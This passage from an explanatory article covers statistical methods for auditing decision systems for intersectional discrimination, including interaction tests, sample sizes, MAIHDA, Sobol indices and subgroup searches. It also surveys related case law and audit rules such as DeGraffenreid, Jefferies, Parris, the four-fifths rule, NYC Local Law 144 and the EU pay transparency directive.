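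The two lenders with equal scores show that the second conclusion is right, but the evidence for the first is weak. In the interaction-only dataset, gender and race take the values 0 and 1, so their product is 1 for Black women and 0 for everyone else. Changing the outcome of Black women alone also changes the averages for all women and all Black applicants. If their approval rate fell by 0.20, the sex gap and the race gap would each become 0.10. This is compounded discrimination by Kanubala and Valera's own definitions. Coding the attributes as −1 and 1 would have produced a pattern close to Model 2's, because the product would then favour two groups and disadvantage the other two. The metrics would have detected that pattern, since Model 2's intersectional gap of 0.60 is well above Model 1's 0.35.

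The sizes of the effects aren't comparable either. If gender and race affected decisions only through the three coefficients, the difference between white men and Black women would be 0.85 + 0.90 = 1.75 in the additive dataset and 2.00 in the interaction-only one. The interaction-only dataset should then have scored higher, but it scored lower, and the dataset with a coefficient of 2.00 for one attribute scored lower still. Something else must have affected the ranking, perhaps the attributes' influence on income and education, which the simulation also allows. Chance may also have affected it, because Kanubala and Valera drew each dataset only once.

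They also rescaled each metric so that its lowest score across the five datasets became 0, whatever its original value, and its highest became 1. The near-zero scores for the unbiased dataset, which they took as a sign that the metrics raise no false alarms, could therefore come from the rescaling. A metric that gave 0.30 to the unbiased dataset and 0.40 to the compounded one would have passed the same check. A better experiment would use datasets with equal intersectional gaps and different contrasts, draw each many times, and report the original scores.

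### How many people a test needs

The contrast is less precise than a single-attribute gap. The overall sex gap averages the sex gaps within the two races, which reduces random error, while the contrast subtracts one from the other, which increases it. With four groups of equal size and similar variability, the contrast's standard error is twice the gap's. In Model 1, the 95% interval is 0.09 to 0.21 for the sex gap and −0.12 to 0.12 for the contrast. So with 1,000 applicants, the lender can't rule out an interaction nearly as large as the sex gap. In Model 3, the interval for the contrast is −0.42 to −0.18, which excludes zero.

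Halving a standard error takes four times as many people. Detecting an interaction as large as a gap therefore takes four times the sample, and detecting an interaction half that size takes 16 times the sample. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, popularized the second figure. The table applies this to approval rates near 0.5 and groups of equal size, with an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% significance level.

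| Size of the effect | Applicants needed for a single-attribute gap | Applicants needed for an interaction contrast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 196 | 785 |
| 0.10 | 785 | 3,140 |
| 0.05 | 3,140 | 12,560 |

An audit just large enough to detect a sex gap of 0.10 would have about an 11% chance of detecting an interaction of 0.05. Unequal group sizes lower that chance further, because the smallest group contributes most of the error. Small interactions also require large clinical trials. In an example from *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials*, the required number of participants rises from 664 for an interaction of 0.6 standard deviations to 10,624 for one of 0.15.

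*How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* explains that the expected size of an interaction depends on its shape. A gap may reverse between two groups, disappear in one of them, or only shrink. Reversals like Model 2's are the easiest to detect. Suppose a study needs 100 people to detect an effect, and a second factor reduces that effect by 70%. According to Data Colada, a blog on research methods, a study of both factors needs 800 people to detect the reduction.

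The same blog warns against the common shortcut of inferring an interaction because an effect is significant in one group but not in the other. Suppose women's approval rate is 0.10 lower than men's among Black applicants and 0.07 lower among white applicants, with 250 people in each combined group. Only the first gap is significant. But the gaps differ by only 0.03, with a standard error of about 0.06, so there is no evidence of an interaction.

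### Comparing two regressions

With more attributes or values, a single contrast is no longer enough, and regression offers a more general test. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, describe the procedure:

1. Fit a regression that predicts the outcome from the main effects of the attributes.
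2. Fit a second regression that also includes terms for their combinations.
3. Use an F-test to check whether the second regression fits better than chance would explain.

The same method can test other explanations. An evaluator can start with factors such as a recording's audio quality and then check whether adding race and gender improves the fit. Herlihy and colleagues stress that such an explanation doesn't reduce the harm, but it may suggest a remedy.

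They applied the test to five commercial speech-recognition systems, using 4,282 recordings of Black and white speakers. When they treated every recording as independent, the test indicated an interaction between race and gender, with p-values below 0.001. But the recordings came from only 105 people, and one person's recordings tend to have similar error rates. After averaging the errors for each speaker, they found clear main effects of race and gender but no evidence of an interaction. An evaluator with several applications from the same person should likewise average that person's errors before testing.

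Herlihy and colleagues rightly add that an interaction may still exist. With 105 speakers in equal groups, a contrast would have to be about 1.1 times the standard deviation of the speakers' error rates for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it, so the test could easily miss a smaller but serious interaction.

They also checked the test on four versions of hospital data, with scores they had generated themselves. It found the interaction in the version that had one, with a p-value of 0.002. It correctly found none when only age mattered, or when age and race had separate effects. In the fourth version, where only the number of diagnoses mattered, the test wrongly indicated an interaction between age and race, even though the regression accounted for diagnoses. A significant result therefore needs a second check, ideally on new data.

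The number of terms limits this approach. Five attributes with four values each have 15 main-effect terms and 1,008 interaction terms. Testing only pairs of attributes reduces the interaction terms to 90 but misses patterns that appear only when three or more attributes are combined.

### Splitting the variation between groups

Epidemiologists handle many combinations with a multilevel model known as MAIHDA, short for "multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy". "Discriminatory accuracy" here means how well group membership predicts a person's outcome, not unlawful discrimination. Instead of a separate term for every interaction, the method estimates how much the combined groups vary around what the main effects predict. Evans, Leckie and colleagues (2024), in *A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity*, set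 out two steps:

1. Fit a model with only an overall mean and a random deviation for each combined group. The variance of these deviations, $\sigma^2_1$, measures all the differences between groups.
2. Add the main effects of the attributes. The remaining variance, $\sigma^2_2$, measures the differences that the main effects don't explain.

The share of between-group variance due to interaction is $\sigma^2_2/\sigma^2_1$. Evans and colleagues demonstrate this with simulated blood-sugar levels for 33,000 people in 384 groups defined by sex, race, education, income and age. The variance fell from 9.33 in the first step to 0.80 in the second, so interaction accounted for about 9% of the differences between groups.

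The method needs many groups. The four groups in the running example would leave only one deviation from the main effects, which isn't enough to estimate a variance. Group size matters less, and some simulations gave accurate results with about 10 people per group on average. Evans and colleagues caution that nobody has thoroughly tested how widely this applies.

Estimates for small groups also move strongly towards the main effects. The second model keeps only a fraction of a group's observed deviation:

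$$\frac{\sigma^2_2}{\sigma^2_2 + \sigma^2_e/n},$$

where $n$ is the group's size and $\sigma^2_e$ is the variance between individuals within groups. In the blood-sugar example, $\sigma^2_e$ is 90.27. A group of 100 keeps 47% of its deviation and a group of 10 keeps only 8%. As with the pooling described earlier, a real interaction in a small group can therefore almost disappear.

For yes-or-no decisions, the standard version calculates the shares in log-odds. Evans and colleagues recommend converting each group's result back into a probability and subtracting the probability predicted from the main effects alone.

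*Sobol indices* split the variation in a similar way, without a multilevel model. They come from global sensitivity analysis, the study of how a system's inputs affect its output, and Bénesse, Gamboa and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis*, applied them to fairness. If sex and race are independent, the variance $V$ of the combined groups' approval rates splits into three parts:

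$$V = V_{\text{sex}} + V_{\text{race}} + V_{\text{sex, race}}.$$

For Model 3, the variance of 0.0256 splits into 0.0100 for sex, 0.0100 for race and 0.0056 for their interaction. The *first-order index* of sex is its own share, 39%. Its *total index* adds the interaction's share and is 61%. A large difference between the two indices means that an attribute acts mainly in combination with others. In Model 2, the first-order indices are zero and the total indices are 100%.

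When attributes are correlated, Bénesse and colleagues use four indices for each attribute, one for each way of including or excluding the effects of correlation and interaction. The lender in the earlier example approved 60% of white and 40% of Black applicants regardless of sex, and most of its male applicants were white. The first-order index for sex is 25% when it includes the correlation with race and zero when it doesn't. Like the earlier split of the sex gap into two parts, these indices show that the gap comes from the racial mix, and they require one complete file.

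Variance shares are easy to misread. In Model 3 the main effects account for 78% of the variation between groups, although nearly all the disadvantage falls on Black women. Their low rate pulls down the averages for all women and all Black applicants, and the calculation counts those lower averages as main effects. *Understanding unequal ageing* describes critics who question what the results of such models reveal about intersectional disadvantage, and a reply that calls their concerns unfounded. For an audit, the safest course is to report each group's rate next to the shares.

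An attribute that explains little of the variation between groups on its own can still matter in combination with others. In Model 2, for example, sex alone would explain nothing. In *Understanding intersectional inequality in access to primary care providers*, age alone explained 48% of the variation between groups in whether people had a primary care provider, and gender alone explained 5%. These figures exclude any effect that gender has only in combination with other attributes.

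### Searching for the worst-treated group

Instead of testing for interaction in general, one can search for the group with the largest disparity. *Maximum subgroup discrepancy* compares a group's share of approved applicants with its share of refused applicants, and takes the largest difference over all groups defined by one or more attributes. In Model 3, Black women make up 13% of those approved and 41% of those refused, a difference of 0.28. The difference is 0.20 both for women as a whole and for Black applicants as a whole, so the search returns Black women.

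*Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* proves that this measure picks out the same group as the size-weighted measure by Kearns and colleagues. For a group with share $w$ of the applicants and approval rate $r_g$, and an overall approval rate $r$, the discrepancy is

$$\frac{w\,\lvert r - r_g\rvert}{r(1-r)}.$$

The denominator is the same for every group, so it doesn't affect which group has the largest value.

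One US census dataset in the paper had 12 attributes and about 56 million possible groups. Mixed-integer optimization, a method for problems in which some variables must be whole numbers, can find the group with the largest disparity without checking each one separately. On samples of 50,000 people, it found groups that provably had the largest disparity. For a broader type of group, defined by a weighted score of attributes, the solver ran out of time before proving that it had found the worst one. It still found larger disparities than the search algorithm by Kearns and colleagues, so a system could pass that algorithm's check while failing the standard the algorithm is meant to test.

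The search finds disparities whether or not they come from an interaction. For Model 1, it returns all Black applicants, or equally all white applicants, because the race gap affects half the population. It does not return Black women, who have the lowest approval rate, because they are a smaller group. Like other size-weighted measures, the search can overlook a severe disparity in a small group. The evaluator should therefore set a minimum group size and also list the groups with the lowest rates, without weighting by size.

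As with a search for cut points, the evaluator should run the search on one part of the data and use another part to measure the disparity of the group it finds.

### Which combinations to add to the separate scores

Group size and prior concern about a group are better criteria for choosing which combinations to add than a test for interaction. Most audits are too small to detect moderate interactions, so requiring a positive test would often exclude a group that needs attention. A group can also be badly off without any interaction, as Black women are in Model 1. Evans and colleagues similarly argue that, in research on intersectionality, a non-significant interaction neither proves nor disproves that people at an intersection have distinct experiences. Once a disparity has been measured, an interaction test can help explain it.

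Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness*, offer a rule based on size. They developed it for training models, but it works for audits too. They compare each chosen group with everyone outside it, and choose three kinds of group:

- every single-attribute group,
- every group defined by a pair of attributes,
- every fully specified combined group that makes up more than a share $\gamma$ of the sample.

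They call the result *subgroup-subset fairness*. Their analysis shows why the list can be long. Apart from slowly growing terms, the error in the largest measured disparity is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(\text{number of groups})}{\text{size of the smallest group}}},$$

where a group's size means the smaller of the number of people inside it and the number outside it. Adding many groups hardly increases the error, but adding one tiny group can increase it a lot.

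If the groups in the earlier file of 10,000 people with five attributes of four values each are about equal in size, the 20 single-attribute groups have about 2,500 members each and the 160 pair groups have about 625. After correcting for 180 tests, a pair group with a rate near 0.5 must differ from everyone else by about 0.075 to be significant. Adding the 640 groups defined by three attributes raises the threshold for pair groups only to about 0.083, but the three-attribute groups must differ by about 0.16 because they have only about 156 members each. The groups defined by all five attributes are too small to qualify.

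The rule matters most when there are many attributes. In the data on US communities with 18 two-valued attributes, only 5 of the 1,180 combinations that occur make up more than 1% of the sample. A rule that kept only large combined groups would leave out almost every community. Single attributes add 36 groups and pairs add 612, and every community belongs to many of these groups.

Kim and colleagues also tested leaving part of the list out of training. Without the single-attribute groups, fairness on single attributes could get worse even when the fully specified groups met their target. Leaving out the pairs made fairness between pair groups slightly worse. Even a very low $\gamma$ did not reliably protect the smallest groups, because fairness on a handful of training examples didn't carry over to new data.

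An auditor shouldn't copy their values of $\gamma$, which ranged from 0.001 to 0.3 and were chosen for the best balance between accuracy and fairness in training. A share of 0.001 is about three comments in a dataset of 3,365 online comments, while a share of 0.3 is more than 18,000 people in a Dutch census dataset of 60,420. An audit instead needs a minimum number of people, based on the margin of error the evaluator can accept.

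Some methods cut the list much further. Rus, Yates and de Rijke (2026), in *Judiciously Reducing Sub-group Comparisons for Learning Intersectional Fair Representations*, trained ranking systems using only a few comparisons. One version compares every group with a single control group. Another compares only two groups that differ on every attribute, such as white men and Black women, and substitutes a larger pair of opposite groups if the most disadvantaged group is too small. The resulting rankings were about as fair as those from comparing all pairs of groups, or fairer. These shortcuts save computing time in training, but an audit has time to make all the comparisons. Comparing only opposite groups would miss Model 2's disparity, because white men and Black women both have an approval rate of 0.20.

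For an audit, the following procedure adapts the rule by Kim and colleagues:

1. Keep the score for every attribute, whatever else the audit adds.
2. Before looking at the results, name any combinations that complaints, earlier audits or known patterns of discrimination make a concern. Include them at any size, with an interval.
3. Add every pair of attributes, and score each group in it that has enough members for the required margin of error.
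4. Add groups defined by three or more attributes if they are large enough. Pairs alone can miss a disparity, as in the earlier example with sex, race and disability.
5. Compare each group's rate with everyone else's, and correct for the number of comparisons.
6. Where a group does badly, calculate what the main effects predict for it. If the prediction is close, the developer should look first at the causes of the single-attribute gaps. If the group does much worse than predicted, the developer should look for a cause specific to that combination.
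7. List the groups that were too small to score, with their sizes and their numbers of favourable decisions.

Like the greedy grouping method from the previous section, this procedure adds combinations as the data allow. But it gives a rate for each named group rather than the greedy method's single overall estimate, which makes it easier to trace a problem to its source.

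## What courts and audit rules look at

Courts had to choose whether to test race and sex separately or together long before anyone audited software. A judge hearing a Black woman's claim can ask whether the employer discriminated by race, then whether it discriminated by sex, and combine the two answers. Or the judge can ask how the employer treated Black women.

### Race or sex, but not the combination

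The best-known example of separate testing is the Eastern District of Missouri's *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., Etc* (1976). The facts here come from the Eighth Circuit's appeal decision, *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977). Before 1970, General Motors employed only one Black woman at its St. Louis plant, a janitor. It hired 154 more from 1970 to 1973. In January 1974 it laid off its most recently hired workers, and the workforce fell from 8,561 to 6,378. Every Black woman except the janitor lost her job. Five of the women who were laid off sued, arguing that the seniority system prolonged the effects of earlier discrimination.

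The trial judge would consider "race discrimination, sex discrimination, or alternatively either, but not a combination of both". He rejected the sex claim partly because the company had hired women before the Civil Rights Act of 1964, but Crenshaw points out that those women were white. He thought the race claim belonged with another lawsuit against the company, although the plaintiffs objected that theirs was not purely a race claim.

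This approach combines findings with an "or", since the employer is liable if the court finds discrimination on at least one ground. This is like checking whether the largest per-attribute gap exceeds a threshold, so an employer using Model 2 would not be liable.

The judge feared that a combined claim would create a "super-remedy" that Congress never intended, and that protected groups would multiply by "the mathematical principles of permutation and combination". An auditor who compares 1,024 groups has a similar problem, but a court usually hears a claim about one group and needn't examine the rest.

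The appeal judges did "not subscribe entirely" to this reasoning. They upheld part of the result on other grounds, following new Supreme Court decisions on seniority systems.

### Comparing Black women with everyone else

In *Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association* (1980), the Fifth Circuit accepted a combined claim of race and sex discrimination. Dafro Jefferies, a Black woman, had applied for several promotions at a community agency in Texas, but every post went to a man or a non-Black woman. The trial court had rejected her race claim because the last post went to a Black man. It had rejected her sex claim partly because women held 16 of the agency's 36 supervisory posts.

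The appeal judges agreed that the race claim failed and sent the sex claim back for more findings. They also held that the trial court had to consider discrimination against Black women separately. Fair treatment of Black men and white women could not clear the employer of that claim. The trial court had to treat both groups as outside Jefferies's own group, so it could compare her treatment with theirs.

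Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act, bans discrimination by "race, color, religion, sex, or national origin". The majority read "or" as covering any or all of these grounds, and noted that Congress had refused to insert "solely" before "sex". Courts had already stopped employers from singling out married women or women with young children, and the majority thought it would be illogical to let employers single out Black women.

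Judge Randall, who wrote the opinion, disagreed on this point in a footnote. The earlier cases combined sex with an apparently neutral characteristic, such as having children, not with a second protected one. She thought they didn't settle whether evidence about white women and Black men was relevant, so the trial court should have considered that question first.

Other appeals courts have since accepted combined claims. In *Lam v. University of Hawai'i* (1994), the Ninth Circuit held that a court can't dismiss an Asian woman's claim just because the employer treated Asian men and white women well. In *Frappied v. Affinity Blackjack Hotel* (2020), the Tenth Circuit allowed a claim combining sex and age, although a separate statute covers age.

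A combined claim can be harder to prove with statistics. Crenshaw describes *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters* (1983), in which a Black woman challenged her employer's promotions. The court wouldn't let her represent all women because she had complained of discrimination as a Black woman, so she couldn't use the company's overall figures for women or for Black employees. The court counted only Black women it considered qualified, and noted that promoting just two to supervisor would have produced the expected number. Black women had held none of the jobs in the top five labour grades from 1976 to 1979, but the group was too small for this to prove her case.

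### The Parris case

The EU Court of Justice faced the question in *Parris v. Trinity College Dublin* (2016), which Howard (2024) describes in *Intersectional discrimination and EU law*. David Parris had worked for the college since 1972. Its pension scheme would pay a surviving partner only if the member had married or entered a civil partnership before turning 60. Parris entered a civil partnership in the UK in 2009, at 63, but Ireland didn't recognise such partnerships until 2011. He therefore could not have met the condition, although he had been with his partner for over 30 years.

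The court considered each ground separately. It found no discrimination by sexual orientation, because the age limit also applied to heterosexual couples and EU law left each country to decide whether to recognise same-sex partnerships. It accepted that the rule treated people who married after 60 less favourably, but found no age discrimination because EU law lets pension schemes set age limits. It then ruled that the combination could not be discriminatory if neither ground was discriminatory in isolation, which is the same "or" rule as in *DeGraffenreid*. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, quotes the court as refusing to recognise a "new category of discrimination".

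Unlike the court, Advocate General Juliane Kokott, who advised it, had found unlawful discrimination on each ground and on the combination. She wanted judges to apply a stricter test of justification when grounds combine. EU Law Analysis (2016), a legal blog, criticised the court for failing to accept the reality of multiple discrimination. Howard argues that the court should revisit the ruling, because people harmed by a combination may otherwise have no remedy.

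Kanubala and Valera cite *Parris* as a case where neither attribute alone would have caused the harm, but separate scores could still have been above zero. Suppose the scheme had equal numbers of older gay, older straight, younger gay and younger straight members, and only the older gay members could not meet the condition. Then half of gay members could meet it, compared with all straight members, and the gap by age would be just as large. By Kanubala and Valera's definitions, this is compounded discrimination. The court rejected the separate claims for legal reasons, not because the groups fared equally.

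### Multiple and intersectional discrimination

In *multiple discrimination*, a person is harmed on two or more grounds and can prove each separately. In *intersectional discrimination*, the harm comes from the combination of grounds. Howard gives the example of an employer who rejects young women because they might take maternity leave, but hires young men and older women. A rejected young woman may be unable to prove discrimination by age or by sex, because the employer can point to young people and women on its staff.

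The terms vary between authors. Some use "multiple" for both kinds. Howard uses "additive" or "compound" for separate harms that add up, while Kanubala and Valera use "compounded" for separate harms plus an interaction. A report should define whichever term it uses.

Real cases can also be hard to classify. In a German experiment that both papers discuss, applicants with a Turkish name got fewer interviews than applicants with a German name, and those who also wore a headscarf got even fewer. Kanubala and Valera treat this as intersectional, while Howard thinks it could be either kind. Calculating the interaction contrast would require a fourth group, applicants with a German name and a headscarf.

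The table applies three tests to the models from the running example, and to a lender that approves 60% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants regardless of sex. All combined groups are the same size, and a gap of at least 0.10 counts as a finding. Courts also weigh evidence other than approval rates, so the table shows only the logic of each test.

| Test | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Race gap only |
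|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap by sex or by race (*DeGraffenreid*, *Parris*) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gap by sex and by race (multiple discrimination) | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Black women below everyone else (*Jefferies*) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the *Jefferies* comparison detects Model 2. But it also gives a finding for the last lender, which ignores sex, so it can't show that the combination caused the harm.

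### An experiment with both tests

Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, compared multiple and intersectional discrimination on data about 21,790 US law school applicants. They invented an admissions rule that used only undergraduate grades and an admission test score, and it accepted 505 people. Their method asks how each applicant would have fared with a different race or sex. For race, it works as follows:

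1. Build a causal model of how race and sex affect grades and test scores.
2. Use the model to estimate the grades and score that a non-white applicant would have had if white.
3. Find the $k$ non-white applicants most similar to the real applicant, and the $k$ white applicants most similar to the estimated version.
4. Subtract the refusal rate of the white group, $p_t$, from that of the non-white group, $p_c$. A positive difference indicates possible discrimination.

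The difference is statistically significant if

$$p_c - p_t > z\sqrt{\frac{p_c(1-p_c)+p_t(1-p_t)}{k}},$$

where $z$ is 1.64 for a single test. Multiple discrimination requires a positive difference in both the race test and the sex test, and $z$ rises to 1.96 to allow for testing twice. For intersectional discrimination, Alvarez and Ruggieri ran one test comparing non-white women with everyone else.

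The data included about 1,830 non-white women. The table shows how many cases each approach found among them, with the number of significant cases in brackets.

| $k$ | Multiple discrimination | Intersectional discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 8 (4) | 130 (130) |
| 50 | 20 (11) | 148 (148) |
| 250 | 40 (24) | 199 (199) |

With $k$ = 15, all 8 cases of multiple discrimination were also among the 130 intersectional cases. The other 122 appeared only in the combined test. The average refusal rates show why:

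| | Sex test | Race test | Combined test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 cases found by both approaches | 0.59 against 0.33 | 0.51 against 0.00 | 0.66 against 0.00 |
| 122 cases found only by the combined test | 0.96 against 0.94 | 0.93 against 0.23 | 0.93 against 0.01 |

For the 122 women, race made a large difference on average and sex made almost none, so they didn't meet the requirement of harm on both grounds.

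Alvarez and Ruggieri present this as the first evidence for legal scholars' concern that a law recognising only multiple discrimination misses intersectional discrimination. However, *DeGraffenreid* and *Parris* required harm on only one ground, and most of the 122 women could probably have relied on the race test. Alvarez and Ruggieri note that lawyers advise clients to focus on the dominant ground. To measure the gap in the law, we would need to know how many of the 130 women had no positive difference in either separate test.

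As Kanubala and Valera point out, the combined test also doesn't isolate an interaction. It compares non-white women with a group that is mostly white, so a strong effect of race alone would produce many cases. The significance formula is unreliable for small groups. If all 15 people in one group are refused and none of the 15 in the other are, the right-hand side of the formula is zero, as though 30 people were enough for certainty.

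The paper gives acceptance figures of 0.06% for non-white women and 2.25% for everyone else. These add up to the overall acceptance rate of 2.31%, so they must be shares of all applicants. The acceptance rates within each group are about 0.7% for non-white women and 2.5% for everyone else.

### The four-fifths rule

US employers often check hiring tools against the 80% rule mentioned earlier, also called the *four-fifths rule*. It comes from the federal *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978) and is a rough test for *disparate impact*, where an apparently neutral practice disadvantages a protected group. Employers calculate the *impact ratio*, a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group, and compare it with 0.80. A ratio above 0.80 can still count as disparate impact if the difference in selection rates is statistically and practically significant,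 and a ratio below 0.80 may not if the numbers are small.

Suppose Model 3 screened 1,000 job applicants instead of loan applicants:

| Group | Applicants | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 500 | 0.675 | 1.00 |
| Women | 500 | 0.475 | 0.70 |
| White | 500 | 0.675 | 1.00 |
| Black | 500 | 0.475 | 0.70 |
| White men | 250 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| White women | 250 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Black men | 250 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
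| Black women | 250 | 0.30 | 0.43 |

Model 3's ratios fall below 0.80 for sex, for race and for the combination, although white women and Black men are well above that threshold. The 95% interval for Black women's ratio is roughly 0.35 to 0.53, so chance can't explain the result.

If the model selected 45% of Black women, the separate ratios for women and for Black applicants would both rise to 0.81 and pass, but the ratio for Black women would be only 0.64. With the other three rates unchanged, any selection rate for Black women from 43% to just under 56% passes both separate tests but fails the combined one.

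In official questions and answers issued in 1979, federal agencies told employers to compare men with women, and racial and ethnic groups with one another. The agencies said employers did not have to compare subgroups such as Black women, but warned that the apparent exclusion of a subgroup might suggest discrimination. In April 2025, an executive order directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority, but it did not change Title VII, and individuals can still sue under that law.

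### New York City's hiring-tool audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires combined figures. An employer that uses an automated tool to substantially assist or replace human judgment in hiring or promotion must have had the tool independently audited for bias within the past year and must publish a summary of the audit.

The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. Two sexes and the seven federal categories of race and ethnicity give 2 + 7 + 14 = 23 ratios. The law doesn't require an audit by age or disability.

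If a tool gives scores instead of decisions, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the overall median. This can miss a disparity that matters in practice. If an employer interviews only the top 5%, one group could have almost nobody in that range even though both groups are equally likely to score above the median.

An auditor may leave out the impact ratio for any category with less than 2% of the people in the data. The summary must then explain why and give the category's size and its selection or scoring rate, so readers can still calculate the ratio. A minimum number of people would be a better cut-off than a percentage, because the precision of a selection rate depends on how many people are in the group. In a file of 100,000 applicants, the auditor could leave out a group of 1,999, even though its selection rate would have a standard error of only about 0.01.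 In a file of 1,000, the auditor would have to include a group of 20, with a standard error of about 0.11. The shares used by Kim and colleagues have the same problem.

The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.43 and keep using the tool, although the figure could support a discrimination claim under other laws.

Few employers seem to have published audits. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling candidates about a tool. They couldn't tell how many of the others had broken Local Law 144, because employers have wide discretion to decide that it doesn't cover their tools. The New York State Comptroller (2025), in *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, found that enforcement was weak. The city's agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's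 auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

### The EU pay transparency directive

The EU's Pay Transparency Directive of 2023 explicitly recognises intersectional discrimination. Howard explains that the directive defines it as discrimination based on "a combination of sex and any other ground" protected by the EU's equality directives on race, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation. The preamble gives examples such as disabled women and women of a different ethnic origin. The directive covers only pay, and its definition requires one of the grounds to be sex, so it would not cover Parris's combination of age and sexual orientation.

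EU countries had to write the directive into national law by 7 June 2026. Some planned to miss that date. The Dutch government, for example, announced in 2025 that it was aiming for January 2027. Employers with at least 150 workers must publish their first pay-gap figures by June 2027.

Those figures compare only women and men. The directive states that its definition of intersectional discrimination doesn't oblige employers to collect data on grounds other than sex. A worker can complain of lower pay as a disabled woman, but the employer's published figures may therefore contain nothing to support or refute the claim. The New York law, by contrast, requires combined figures but creates no new discrimination claim based on them.

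### What to put in the report

A report that serves both separate and combined tests should contain:

1. The decision, the dates, the source of the data and the auditor's relationship to the employer or developer. It should also say how many people have no recorded value for each attribute.
2. The number of people and favourable decisions in every combined group. Readers can calculate all the other rates and ratios from this table, including any comparison that a court prefers. If privacy rules prevent publication of small counts, the auditor should keep the full table for regulators.
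3. Rates, differences and impact ratios for each attribute and for the combined groups, with intervals. The report should name the group with the highest rate, because every impact ratio depends on it.
4. Three comparisons for each combined group of concern. For Black women, these are with everyone else, with Black men and with white women. Under Model 3, Black women's rate is 0.35 below that of both Black men and white women. Under the lender with only a race gap, it equals Black men's rate, which shows that sex made no difference.
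5. The groups left out of the ratios, with the reason.
6. Any legal justification, stated separately from the figures. In *Parris*, a legal exception excused the difference in treatment by age, but the difference still existed. An auditor who leaves out such a gap because the law allows it also hides its contribution to a combined disadvantage.
7. The attributes that the audit did not cover, such as age and disability in an audit that does only what New York requires.
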